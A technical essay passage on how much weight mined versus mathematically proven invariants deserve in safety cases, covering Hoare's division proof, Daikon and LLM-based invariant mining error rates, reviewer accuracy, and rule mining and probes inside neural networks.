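# Mined and proven invariants as evidence in safety cases for learned systems

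## Invariants, proofs and safety cases

An invariant is a property claimed to hold every time a system reaches a given point, such as "the returned value is never negative". An engineer can watch the system run and keep the properties that never failed, which are called mined (or likely) invariants. A proven invariant is one that an engineer has deduced mathematically for every input in a stated domain. Either kind can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The two kinds don't deserve the same weight, as a program of a few lines can show.

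### One property, seen and proven

The function below uses repeated subtraction to divide one whole number by another. It comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a 1969 paper that helped found the study of program proof.

```
divide(x, y):
    r := x
    q := 0
    while y ≤ r:
        r := r − y
        q := 1 + q
    return q, r
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, r starts at 17 and falls to 12, 7 and 2, while q rises from 0 to 3, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2. The property x = r + y × q holds each time the program reaches the `while` line. In this example, the four arrivals give 17 + 0, 12 + 5, 7 + 10 and 2 + 15, all equal to 17.

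Suppose a tester who has never read the code runs the function 1,000 times, drawing x at random from 0 to 999 and y from 1 to 99, and records all four values at every arrival. Tools such as Daikon, which the UW Program Languages and Software Engineering Group present in *The Daikon invariant detector*, automate this kind of observation. The equation holds each time, but so does "q is never more than 999", which is false because q reaches 5,000 when x = 5,000 and y = 1. The tester can't distinguish the true property from the false one using these records alone. Hoare thought most programmers worked this way, and that after trying a reasonable variety of cases, a programmer "believes that it will always work".

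A proof instead starts from the text of the program and uses mathematical induction. It shows that the property is true at the start and that each step preserves it, so the property is true after any number of steps. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call these two parts initiation and consecution, and use the name "inductive invariant" only for a property that passes both.

At the start, r = x and q = 0, so r + y × q = x + y × 0 = x. The equation holds on the first arrival.

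For the step, suppose that x = r + y × q on some arrival, and that y ≤ r, so that the program goes round the loop again. The new values are r′ = r − y and q′ = 1 + q. Then:

```
r′ + y × q′ = (r − y) + y × (1 + q)
            = (r − y) + (y + y × q)
            = ((r − y) + y) + y × q
            = r + y × q
            = x
```

Hoare uses only non-negative numbers, so subtracting y from r and adding it back restores r only if r was at least y, which the loop test guarantees. The equation holds before the first pass and each pass preserves it, so it holds after any number of passes for every x and y, including the thousands of pairs the tester never tried. When the loop stops, its test has just failed, so r is less than y. Together with the equation, this makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

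The same method does not support the claim "q is never more than 999". The claim holds at the start, but a pass that begins with q = 999 ends with q = 1,000.

A failed induction does not necessarily mean that the property is false. For example, "q is never more than x" is true in every run where y is at least 1. Yet the induction step fails, because the property alone permits x = 3, q = 3, r = 5 and y = 5, values that no run ever reaches, and one more pass makes q equal to 4. Adding the equation x = r + y × q repairs the proof, since it forces x to be at least y × q, and so at least q. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) makes the general point that a property can stay true throughout a loop without being an inductive invariant.

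A successful proof of the equation doesn't show that the program finishes. If y = 0, each pass subtracts nothing, so r never shrinks and the loop runs forever. The equation remains true on every pass, but the caller never gets an answer. Hoare says that his rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives a version for the verification tool Why3 that can be proved to finish, because it requires y to be greater than 0 and names r as the quantity that shrinks on every pass. The tester's 1,000 runs also missed the problem, because y was never 0.

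In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces program proof to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, followed by papers by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969.

### Three readings of "it always holds"

People say "it always holds" of all these properties, and they can mean quite different things by it.

On the observed reading, the property held in every case checked. If 1,000 runs produced no violation, that supports a claim about those runs but no claim about run 1,001. It also makes the property a reasonable candidate for further checking, since a single counterexample would have ruled it out.

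On the statistical reading, the property fails with probability at most p on one use drawn at random from the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in practice, with their frequencies. This bound covers future uses, so one can plan with it. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the system handles a million uses a year, the expected number of violations is at most 100 a year. Safety requirements often take this form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an objective for an advanced AI system that caps the acceptable probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people at one in ten million per year.

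Estimating p from the record requires assuming that the test cases were drawn independently from the operating distribution, that the checker would have detected a violation, and that the system in use is the one the tester ran. Any of these assumptions can be false. If one user in fifty types a zero for y, the function hangs on 2% of uses, but none of the 1,000 runs shows the failure. Even if every assumption is true, the record supports only a bound on p at some confidence level. A property that fails once in 10,000 uses will pass 1,000 independent tests about nine times out of ten.

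On the universal reading, the property holds for every input in a stated domain, so it can be relied on even for inputs that nobody has tried. This includes inputs that an adversary picks to cause trouble, where an input's rarity in ordinary use is no protection.

An upper bound p on the failure probability, however small, does not show that no input fails. An input that fails every time is compatible with a failure probability of one in a billion, or even zero if that input never occurs in ordinary use. The bound would rule out failing inputs if the system were deterministic and every input in the domain had a probability greater than p, because a single failing input would then push the failure probability above p. But probabilities add up to 1, so for p = 1 in 1,000 the domain must have fewer than 1,000 inputs. The tester's small range already contains 99,000 pairs of x and y. Running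 all of them would amount to a proof over that range for a deterministic program, but the range for most real systems is far too large to test exhaustively.

If a property is proven for every input in a domain, and the proof describes the system that is actually running, the property fails in use no more often than inputs arrive from outside that domain.

### Learned systems

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. The main example is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. A network can have billions of weights. During training, an algorithm changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples.

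Suppose a network learns division from a large table of worked examples. The tester can still check x = r + y × q on each answer, but the network has no loop that subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the second half of Hoare's proof does not apply. The trained network is still a fixed calculation, and one can in principle reason about it mathematically, but that reasoning has to work from the weights, which nobody wrote with a proof in mind.

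Division is also an unusually easy example, because everyone agrees on the right answer. Furia and colleagues describe a loop invariant as a generalized form of the postcondition, the condition that the finished result must satisfy. In Hoare's program, the result must satisfy x = r + y × q and r < y, and dropping the second condition leaves the invariant. Someone who knows what the code is for therefore has a good idea where to look for the invariant.

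Most learned systems have no full specification of their behaviour. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers train a generative model on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover afterwards what it can do, rather than engineering it line by line to a specification. That objective is precise, but it does not help derive a safety property such as "never gives a dangerous dose".

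Networks that steer physical processes can be exceptions, because engineers may be able to say exactly what they want. Furia and colleagues note that in the study of dynamical systems, an invariant is a region of states that the system never leaves once inside. Staying inside that region is a perfectly good specification. More often, the properties available for a learned system come from observing it or from a partial list of things that must not happen.

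### Safety cases and what an auditor decides

A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety cases*, the 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, for instance that reactor fuel will remain an intact barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim.

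The division function would need a very small safety case. The claim is that it returns the right quotient and remainder whenever x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The evidence is the proof, including the proof of termination. The argument also has to show that the code in use is the code in the proof, and that something upstream rejects y = 0.

The argument is the part of a safety case most easily left out. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), also written for ONR's inspectors, urges caution about submissions with vast amounts of evidence and very little argument. An example would be a submission that claims an invariant always holds and cites a thousand runs without a violation, but doesn't explain why those runs justify the claim.

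Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. In 1957, a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* credits the fire with Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and the creation of a nuclear inspectorate. According to Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, the Act, passed in 1959 and revised in 1965, introduced licensing and the duty to produce a safety case. Other British industries followed, often after disasters of their own, as the offshore oil industry did after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Under such a regime, the operator bears the burden of proof. As Buhl and colleagues put it, the system is assumed to be unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise.

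Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is less clear. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases does better than regulation without them, and they note that aircraft certification does not require them, even though aircraft accident rates are extremely low. Some safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel, and the official review was scathing about its safety case. ONR reproduces the review's list of common faults, which includes safety cases that set out to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and audits that look at the process and not the substance.

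Here, an auditor is someone independent of the developer who judges whether a safety case is adequate. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. According to Dallas's guidance, inspectors rarely read everything. They take samples, mostly where the stakes, novelty or uncertainty are high, and trace a few details down to the underlying data. They should also work out what they expect to find before reading much of the submission, because the most serious defects are often omissions, which the submission itself seldom reveals. They can reject a case they find inadequate.

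AI developers are only now starting to hire auditors of this kind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that third parties with access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when an important one stops being true. Stan reported in December 2026 (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

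Much of the evidence these auditors see will be records without failures. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that current safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on the developer having found nothing wrong at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. The objection seems right, but an auditor of a learned system has fewer such decisions to inspect and will seldom have a proof of the property that matters most. Auditors who rejected everything short of a proof would have very little evidence left, but if they accepted every clean record, they would also accept "q is never more than 999". How much, then, should a property count if nobody has ever seen it fail but nobody has proven it either?

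## How likely invariants are mined from program runs, and how often they are wrong

If an engineer had a good reason to write down a property, tests that fail to break it give further reason to believe it. But those tests may be the only reason to believe a property that a tool generated along with thousands of others and kept because no test broke it. Daikon, the most widely used tool for mining invariants, selects properties this way, and several studies have measured how often the ones it keeps are false.

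### From a running program to a list of properties

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon's method. The tool first instruments the program, which means adding code that records the values of its variables each time it enters or leaves a procedure and, if the user wants, each time it reaches the top of a loop. The user then runs the program on a set of tests. Each arrival at a recording point produces one sample, the set of values the variables had at that moment.

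Daikon then adds derived quantities, such as the length or sum of a list, and fills in each template in its library with every suitable combination of quantities. The templates include "x is constant", "x is never zero", "x lies between a and b", "x ≤ y" and "z = ax + by + c". The library grew to 75 kinds of invariant by 2007 (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, 2007).

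Daikon goes through the samples in turn and drops a candidate for good the first time a sample violates it. The 2001 paper gives the example of a function that adds y to a stored number. The first four calls on record were:

| Number before | y | Number after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

The candidate "the number stays the same" fails on the first call. "The new number is odd" holds on the first call but fails on the second. "The new number is the old number plus 1" holds on every call, and Ernst and colleagues list it among the properties that this record supports. It is still false of the function, because the function adds y, and y happened to be 1 in every recorded call.

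The library also limits what Daikon can find, because its templates relate at most three variables. Daikon would therefore never report x = r + y × q, the central equation in Hoare's division program. But it would probably report that y lies between 1 and 99, because the tester drew y uniformly from that range.

### The test for coincidence

If a program reaches some point only five times, many properties will hold there by chance. Daikon therefore reports a surviving candidate only if it is unlikely to have held by chance. Ernst and colleagues explain the test with the property "x is never zero".

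Suppose that the recorded values of x spread over a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but that none of the values is zero. If every number in the range were equally likely, one sample would miss zero with probability 1 − 1/r. The probability that s independent samples all miss it is then:

```
(1 − 1/r)^s
```

Daikon reports the property only if this probability is below a limit that the user chooses. The 2001 paper uses 1%. With r = 100, the probability after 100 samples is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so Daikon does not report the property. Getting below 1% requires 459 samples, because s must exceed ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 458.2. With r = 1,000, it requires 4,603 samples.

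Passing the test makes it unlikely that x takes all hundred values equally often and zero just didn't come up. The test offers little protection if zero is rare. Suppose x is zero once in 10,000 uses. The chance that 459 samples contain no zero is then about 96%, and if so, Daikon will report "x is never zero" with a nominal coincidence probability of under 1%. If the testers never supply an input that makes x zero, the property will pass however many samples they collect beyond 459. Ernst and colleagues state that the limit is for deciding whether a property is worth showing to the user and is not a confidence that the property is correct on all inputs. In *Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference*, Stein, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) avoid assuming an even spread by attaching an estimated probability to each property, starting from prior data or expert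 knowledge.

The samples may also be less independent than the formula assumes. In one experiment, Ernst and colleagues ran a short array-summing program on 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. Daikon found the important property, that the result equals the sum of the array. It also reported an upper limit on the elements at the top of the loop, but not at the program's entry, although the arrays were the same in both places. The program recorded each array many times in the loop, so Daikon had more samples there but no new information. The developers later changed the tool to discount such repeats.

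The same run produced "the array has between 7 and 13 elements", which describes the test generator, not the program. When the researchers drew lengths and values from a different distribution with the same averages, the properties specific to the old tests disappeared and the important ones stayed. An auditor can ask for the tests to be redrawn in the same way. Adding tests from the old distribution is less informative because they tend to miss the same inputs. The list of mined invariants can therefore stabilize as the test suite grows and still contain false ones.

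### Many candidates at once

A 1% limit per property is less strict than it sounds because Daikon checks so many properties. Ernst and colleagues applied it to `replace`, a 563-line program that substitutes text. At an average recording point, Daikon had 71 quantities to consider, 52 of them single numbers. A single template relating three numbers gives 22,100 candidates at such a point, one for each way of choosing three numbers from 52, and the tests reached 40 points.

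Most candidate invariants fail within a few samples. But suppose there are 100,000 candidates of the form "x is never zero", each with 459 samples, and each x actually takes 100 values, including zero, equally often. About 990 of these false candidates will show no zero and pass the test. Ernst and colleagues therefore recommend that, in practice, the limit on the probability of passing by chance be much smaller than 1%. To expect no more than one false report among the 100,000, the user would set the limit at 1 in 100,000 and collect 1,146 samples for each candidate, which is only about two and a half times as much data. Statisticians also have general corrections for this sort of selection. Neither approach helps much with rare values, because a variable that is zero once in 10,000 uses will still usually pass.

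Some newer tools measure the rate of coincidence instead of assuming a distribution. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (Hè, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogram, which looks for relationships among traffic counters, such as the traffic leaving a router roughly equalling the total on its outgoing links. Autogram sets each candidate's margin of error on 70% of the data and measures how often the candidate holds on the other 30%. It also runs candidates on randomly shuffled data, where any agreement is accidental, and sets the pass mark high enough to reject what it finds there. An auditor should still check what "invariant" means in such a report, because Hè and colleagues accept properties that hold most of the time, including one that held in only 68.6% of cases.

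### Candidates from a language model

Daikon judges candidates without reading the program's code. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) instead presents Oca, a tool in which a language model reads the code and proposes the candidates. (Ernst is also the lead author of the Daikon papers.) For each entry to and exit from a Java method, Oca gives the model the method's code and a description of the surrounding class, and the model proposes up to five properties. Oca inserts the usable ones into the program as checks and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a candidate as held if the tests checked it at least once and never found it false. Oca does not test whether a property held by coincidence, so it may report one as held after a single check.

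A method from Spring, a Java framework, shows the difference. The method converts a collection of items into another type. Oca reported that the method returns the collection unchanged if it already has an acceptable type. Daikon reported only that the method does not change one internal field.

Because Oca's candidates can call the program's own code, a check can alter the program it is checking. Oca looks for tests that begin to fail once the checks are in place and disables the candidates responsible. It can't detect an alteration that doesn't make any test fail.

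Arvan and colleagues compared the error rates of Daikon and Oca using 50 held invariants from each tool, covering 19 methods in six large Java projects. One author rewrote Daikon's output as Java expressions so that the other two could not tell which tool had produced each invariant. Those two judged each invariant against the code and the programmers' evident intent. They classed 38 of Daikon's 50 invariants (76%) and 9 of Oca's (18%) as false positives.

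These samples are small, and their Wilson 95% confidence intervals run from 63% to 86% for Daikon and from 10% to 31% for Oca. The intervals are probably too narrow, because invariants from the same method tend to be right or wrong together. Treating each sample as only 19 independent cases widens them to 54% to 90% for Daikon and 7% to 40% for Oca, which still do not overlap.

The two reviewers disagreed on 11 invariants, and a third author decided. The paper has only three authors, so that person must have also prepared the sample and known where each invariant came from. Any bias in those decisions can't explain the result, because reversing all 11 would still leave Daikon with at least 18 more false positives than Oca. Daikon was also at a disadvantage on three of the six projects, where it worked from a partial record of the runs, and a skipped run might have eliminated some of its false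 candidates.

The gap seems real, and it matters for how an auditor reads a clean record. Both tools relied on the projects' own test suites, so most of the difference must come from the candidates they proposed. After the same tests, a candidate that a person or model had a reason to propose is more likely to be true than one generated from a template. But 18% is still a high error rate. If the sample were representative, about 3,700 of the 20,518 Oca invariants that held on the six projects would be false. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a stronger one might do better.

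### Why the published rates differ so much

An earlier manual count also found that most of Daikon's output was unusable. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) examined 499 Daikon invariants from 35 methods in C# projects. Two raters read the code around each invariant and judged 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant, meaning that they concerned nothing the method used. Among properties of a method's inputs, 50.2% were invalid, compared with 36.8% of properties of its results.

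One of the invalid invariants shows that even a large record of runs can fail to test a property. The method `Increment` adds a value to a counter, and Daikon reported that the counter is always zero before the call. The test suite called `Increment` many times, but never twice on the same counter, so no call could have broken the property.

Hellendoorn and colleagues also trained a neural network to tell valid invariants from invalid ones. With access to the method's code, the network ranked a valid invariant above an invalid one about 83% of the time. A version given only the invariant did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the explanation that Oca has an advantage because the code contains information about validity that the recorded values lack.

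Other counts of incorrect invariants are much lower. Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that a static checker, a program that analyses code without running it, could prove over 95% of Daikon's properties in their Java experiments. *Understanding User Understanding*, a 2012 study by Staats, Hong and colleagues, cites work by Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer in which an average of 10% of the invariants mined from Eiffel programs were incorrect. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants in the 2012 study itself were incorrect.

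| Source | What the tool ran on | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst and colleagues, 2007 | Java programs, Daikon | under 5% not provable |
| Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer | Eiffel programs with large test suites | 10% on average, from 0% to 60% |
| Staats and colleagues | three small Java classes, Daikon | 17% to 35% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | 35 methods in C# projects, Daikon | 43%, plus 26% irrelevant |
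| Arvan and colleagues | 19 methods in large Java projects, Daikon | 76% |
| Arvan and colleagues | the same projects, Oca | 18% |

Differences between the programs probably explain part of the spread. A stack or a small matrix class can behave in only a few ways, and random tests can cover most of them, whereas a method in a large project depends on many conditions that its tests never vary. The judges also used different standards. The raters in the C# study called an invariant invalid only on convincing evidence that it did not hold, and they say their count of valid invariants is probably a little high. Arvan and colleagues required a valid invariant to follow from the code and its purpose, so they counted an invariant as false if its only support was that no run had violated it. The second standard is closer to that of a safety case, where the developer bears the burden of proof.

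No single figure from this table will carry over to a new system. An auditor who wants an error rate for a particular system should draw a random sample of its mined properties and have people who know the code look for counterexamples.

### False invariants that help

A false invariant can still be useful. Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on `StackAr`, a small Java class that implements a stack, a collection from which the newest item is removed first. Daikon reported that no item on the stack is ever null, Java's marker for no object. The class does allow null items, so the property is false, but it shows the developer that no test ever put one on the stack. A list of mined invariants can therefore be read as a description of the tests, in which each false entry points to a test to add.

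Mined properties can also expose faults in the program. Arvan and colleagues took 25 known bugs from five Java projects. For each bug, they ran Oca and Daikon on the faulty version without the tests that reveal the bug. They then ran those tests and looked for invariants that failed on the faulty version but held in every test of the repaired one. Oca exposed 9 of the 25 bugs and Daikon exposed 4.

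This is weaker evidence for Oca than the false-positive comparison. The 95% intervals overlap, at 20% to 55% for Oca and 6% to 35% for Daikon. Five of Oca's nine successes also came from a single project, Collections, where Daikon had one. On the other 20 bugs, Oca had four successes and Daikon had three.

Each success in this experiment was an invariant that was false of the program it was mined from. One of the bugs was in a method that computes a sum of squared errors, which cannot be negative. Both tools inferred that the result is at least zero, but on one input, rounding made the faulty method return about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which violated the invariant and exposed the bug. The invariant was close to what the programmers intended, but it is not exactly right even for the repaired method. The documentation allows that method to return "not a number" when there is too little data, and Java does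 not count that value as at least zero.

A developer hunting for bugs can tolerate many false invariants because each one wastes only a few minutes. In a safety case, a false invariant supports a conclusion that may be wrong, and no failing test will reveal it. Tool papers often measure success by bugs found, so an auditor should not treat a good result on that measure as evidence that the invariants are true.

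### How well people judge mined invariants

Nimmer and Ernst (2002) gave Daikon's candidates to a static checker, but a reviewer without such a tool has to rely on judgment to find the false ones. Staats and colleagues tested that judgment with 30 students at two South Korean universities. Each student studied one of three small Java classes for 20 to 25 minutes and then had 35 to 60 minutes to mark its 84 to 127 Daikon invariants as correct or incorrect. To establish the right answers, the researchers checked every invariant with 100,000 random tests and a separate 24-hour run, then examined by hand those that had not been falsified.

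On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the university and the class they reviewed. In the worst group, undergraduates reviewing `StackAr`, 35% of the invariants were false before review, and at their average accuracy about 30% of the ones they accepted would still be false. Graduate students reviewing a matrix class cut the share from 18% to about 7%.

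Staats and colleagues could not find out what made the task hard. Experience, grades and the complexity of the invariant all failed to predict success. They found some patterns among the false invariants that nearly everyone accepted. One such invariant was that `StackAr` returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This fails if someone puts a null item on the stack. The tests in the 2007 Daikon paper had missed that unusual case, and the reviewers apparently overlooked it too.

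The participants were students working on paper with unfamiliar code, but a recent experiment gives little reason to expect professionals to do better. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge properties that a language model had written about the results of short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct properties but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and experience made no measurable difference.

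Their approval was therefore weak evidence that a property was true. They accepted 74% of the true properties and 51% of the false ones, so if half the properties on a list are true, about 59% of those that such a reviewer approves will be true. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong. Written explanations of the properties did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the property made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than a complete one did. A developer's commentary on a list of mined invariants could easily have the same effect on an auditor.

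The programmers took an average of 123 seconds to correctly reject a false property and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. In follow-up sessions, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud. These developers mostly worked through a failing example after they had begun to suspect a property, and only occasionally tried to break one that looked right. An auditor should try to break every property that matters, starting with inputs that the tests left out. The patterns that Staats and colleagues found suggest looking at return values that double as error signals and at variables that other code can change without any check.

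## How regularities are mined inside a neural network

Daikon records variables that a programmer has named. A neural network has no such variables, but it computes thousands to billions of intermediate numbers on every input, and an engineer can record those instead. An internal regularity is a pattern in these numbers that accompanied a given behaviour in all or nearly all sampled cases.

### From activations to rules

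A simple network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In the most common design, it passes on the total if that is positive and zero if it isn't, a step called ReLU. The number it passes on is its activation. Engineers call a neuron "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

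Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their mining method on a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons, here called A to D:

```
A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)              B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
C = ReLU(0.5 × A − 0.2 × B)    D = ReLU(−0.5 × A + 0.1 × B)
score 1 = C − D                score 2 = D − C
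```

For the input (1, −1), A is 2, B is 0, C is 1 and D is 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network predicts class 1.

The method, which became the tool Prophecy, produces rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property". The engineer chooses the output property in advance, and the tool mines only the condition. It first runs the network on many inputs and records the neurons at one layer, along with whether the property held. For the first layer and the property "the network chooses class 1", the paper gives five records:

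| Input | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

Prophecy then fits a decision tree, which splits the records on one neuron at a time to make the outcomes in each group as uniform as possible. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, and the tool discards a path if even one record on it has the wrong outcome. Here it discards "A on, B on" because (1, 0) and (4, 3) have different outcomes. It keeps the rule "A on, B off → class 1", whose support (the number of records in which the condition applied and the property held) is 2.

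That rule is true of every input, because C is then positive and D is zero. But a tree that split on B first would have stopped at the shorter rule "B off → class 1", which also has a support of 2 and no exceptions. Entropy and Gini impurity, the two usual measures for choosing a split, would both pick B first on these records. The shorter rule is false, because the input (−1, 0) turns both A and B off and the two scores tie at zero. The same tie occurs across half of the region where B is off. Five records can't distinguish the true rule from the false one, just as the tester's 1,000 runs of the division function couldn't.

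Prophecy sorts the surviving rules by support and tests them on held-out inputs, which it did not use to build the tree. It can also pass them to a verifier. The mining is fast. On a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions, Gopinath and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per layer to process 384,221 inputs. One of the resulting rules, for the advice "clear of conflict", had a support of 109,417.

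### Three digit rules on new images

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, apply the finished tool to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network learned from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. By then the tool could also use thresholds other than zero, such as "activation at most 5.02". The paper prints three example rules, none of which had an exception in the training data:

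| Outcome | Training support | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read as 2 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly read as 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misread | 54 | 80% | 30% |

A rule's precision is the share of images meeting its condition that have the stated outcome. Its recall is the share of images with that outcome that meet the condition. Recall matters in a safety case because a rule supports no claim about inputs that don't meet its condition. The rule for 2 leaves out more than four-fifths of the twos that the network classifies correctly.

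The paper does not report the number of test images behind each percentage, but the recalls limit the possibilities if the test set was the standard one. That set has 892 fives, so the rule for 5 applied to at most 697 images, and probably to about 690. With no exceptions among 690, the 95% interval for the rule's precision is 99.4% to 100%. The precision of the rule for misread images is much less certain. That rule's percentages fit 12 correct cases out of 15, or a multiple such as 24 out of 30. For 12 out of 15, the interval is 55% to 93%.

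The precision printed for the rule for 2, 94.66%, may be a misprint. The paper also gives each rule an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and this rule's score is 31.11%. With the printed recall, a precision of 94.66% would give an F1 score of 30.87%, while a score of 31.11% would require a precision of about 99.4%. At least one of the three printed figures is therefore wrong. If it is the precision, the rule had about one exception in roughly 200 test images, rather than about ten.

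The three rules rank in the same order by support and by how well they hold up, but three rules are too few to show that rules with more support hold up better. They also don't all use the same layer or the same kind of condition, and one of them predicts errors. That rule's support of 54 is doubtful, because the paper gives its training recall as 50.29%, and 54 is not 50.29% of any whole number.

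The rule for 5 had an unusual advantage because it uses the network's last layer, whose ten neurons are the scores for the ten digits. Its condition requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be below 1,779. Only 9, with a limit of 2,664, could still score higher than 5. Most of the rule therefore restates how the network picks its answer, although its record still shows that the images it covered were fives. Gopinath and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a layer too close to the output gives uninteresting properties. An auditor should check which layer a rule comes from before giving weight to its precision.

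The tool did much worse on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images of cars and trucks. CLIP had labelled 400 of the images correctly and 97 wrongly. The rule for correct labels had a support of 277 and no exceptions in training, but its test precision was 66.99%.

Even that figure is no better than chance. The printed recalls imply that the test set contained 100 correctly labelled images and 49 wrongly labelled ones, so 67.1% of the labels were correct. The rule for wrong labels was right in 4 cases out of 11, or 36%, when 33% of the labels were wrong. In a second attempt, the researchers mined cars and trucks separately, and the rule for correctly labelled cars reached 59%. A rule that only recognised cars would have reached 70%. These numbers don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the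 CLIP rules show potential. With so many activations and so few images, a tree can easily find a condition that fits by accident.

### Patterns shared by a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) take all the training images of one digit and look for neurons that behave the same way on nearly all of them. The result is a neural activation pattern, a list of which neurons should be on and which should be off.

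The mining needs only a counter for each neuron. For example, for every training image of a zero, the program adds 1 to the counter of each neuron that is on. It then adds a neuron to the "on" list if the neuron was on for at least a share δ of those images, and to the "off" list if it was on for at most 1 − δ. All other neurons are left out of the pattern. With δ = 0.99, a neuron can be listed despite exceptions in up to 1% of the images.

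Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, which may seem backwards. More neurons qualify for the lists, and an image must match all of them to follow the pattern. Adding up the paper's counts for the ten digits shows the effect on the 10,000 test images:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
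| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For example, at δ = 1.00, 967 of the 980 zeros follow the pattern for zero, but so do 20 images of other digits. At δ = 0.99, 775 zeros and only one other image follow it.

The mining step for a digit uses no images of other digits, so it shows only that if a training image is a zero, the pattern nearly always appears. A safety case would usually need the converse, that if the pattern appears, the image is a zero. Evidence for the converse has to come from the right-hand column of the table or from a verifier, which Geng and colleagues also used. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they found no patterns at δ = 1.00 and had to allow exceptions.

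### Probes and sparse features in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of activations for each token. Single neurons in these models rarely correspond to anything recognisable, so researchers usually look for combinations. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold t:

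```
w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t   →   the behaviour follows
```

A probe is the same kind of statement as a Prophecy rule, with a weighted sum in place of a list of neurons. Researchers fit the weights to examples with known outcomes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the outcome is whether the model will answer a question correctly, and the probe uses activations from before the model starts writing. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position and held out 20% of the training data for validation. Choosing the probe with the best validation score inflates its score on the validation data, so an auditor should look for a result on a third set of data.

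Information can be present in a model's activations even when a probe performs poorly. When one model reasoned at length, a linear probe ranked a success above a failure 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network reading the same activations did so 76% of the time.

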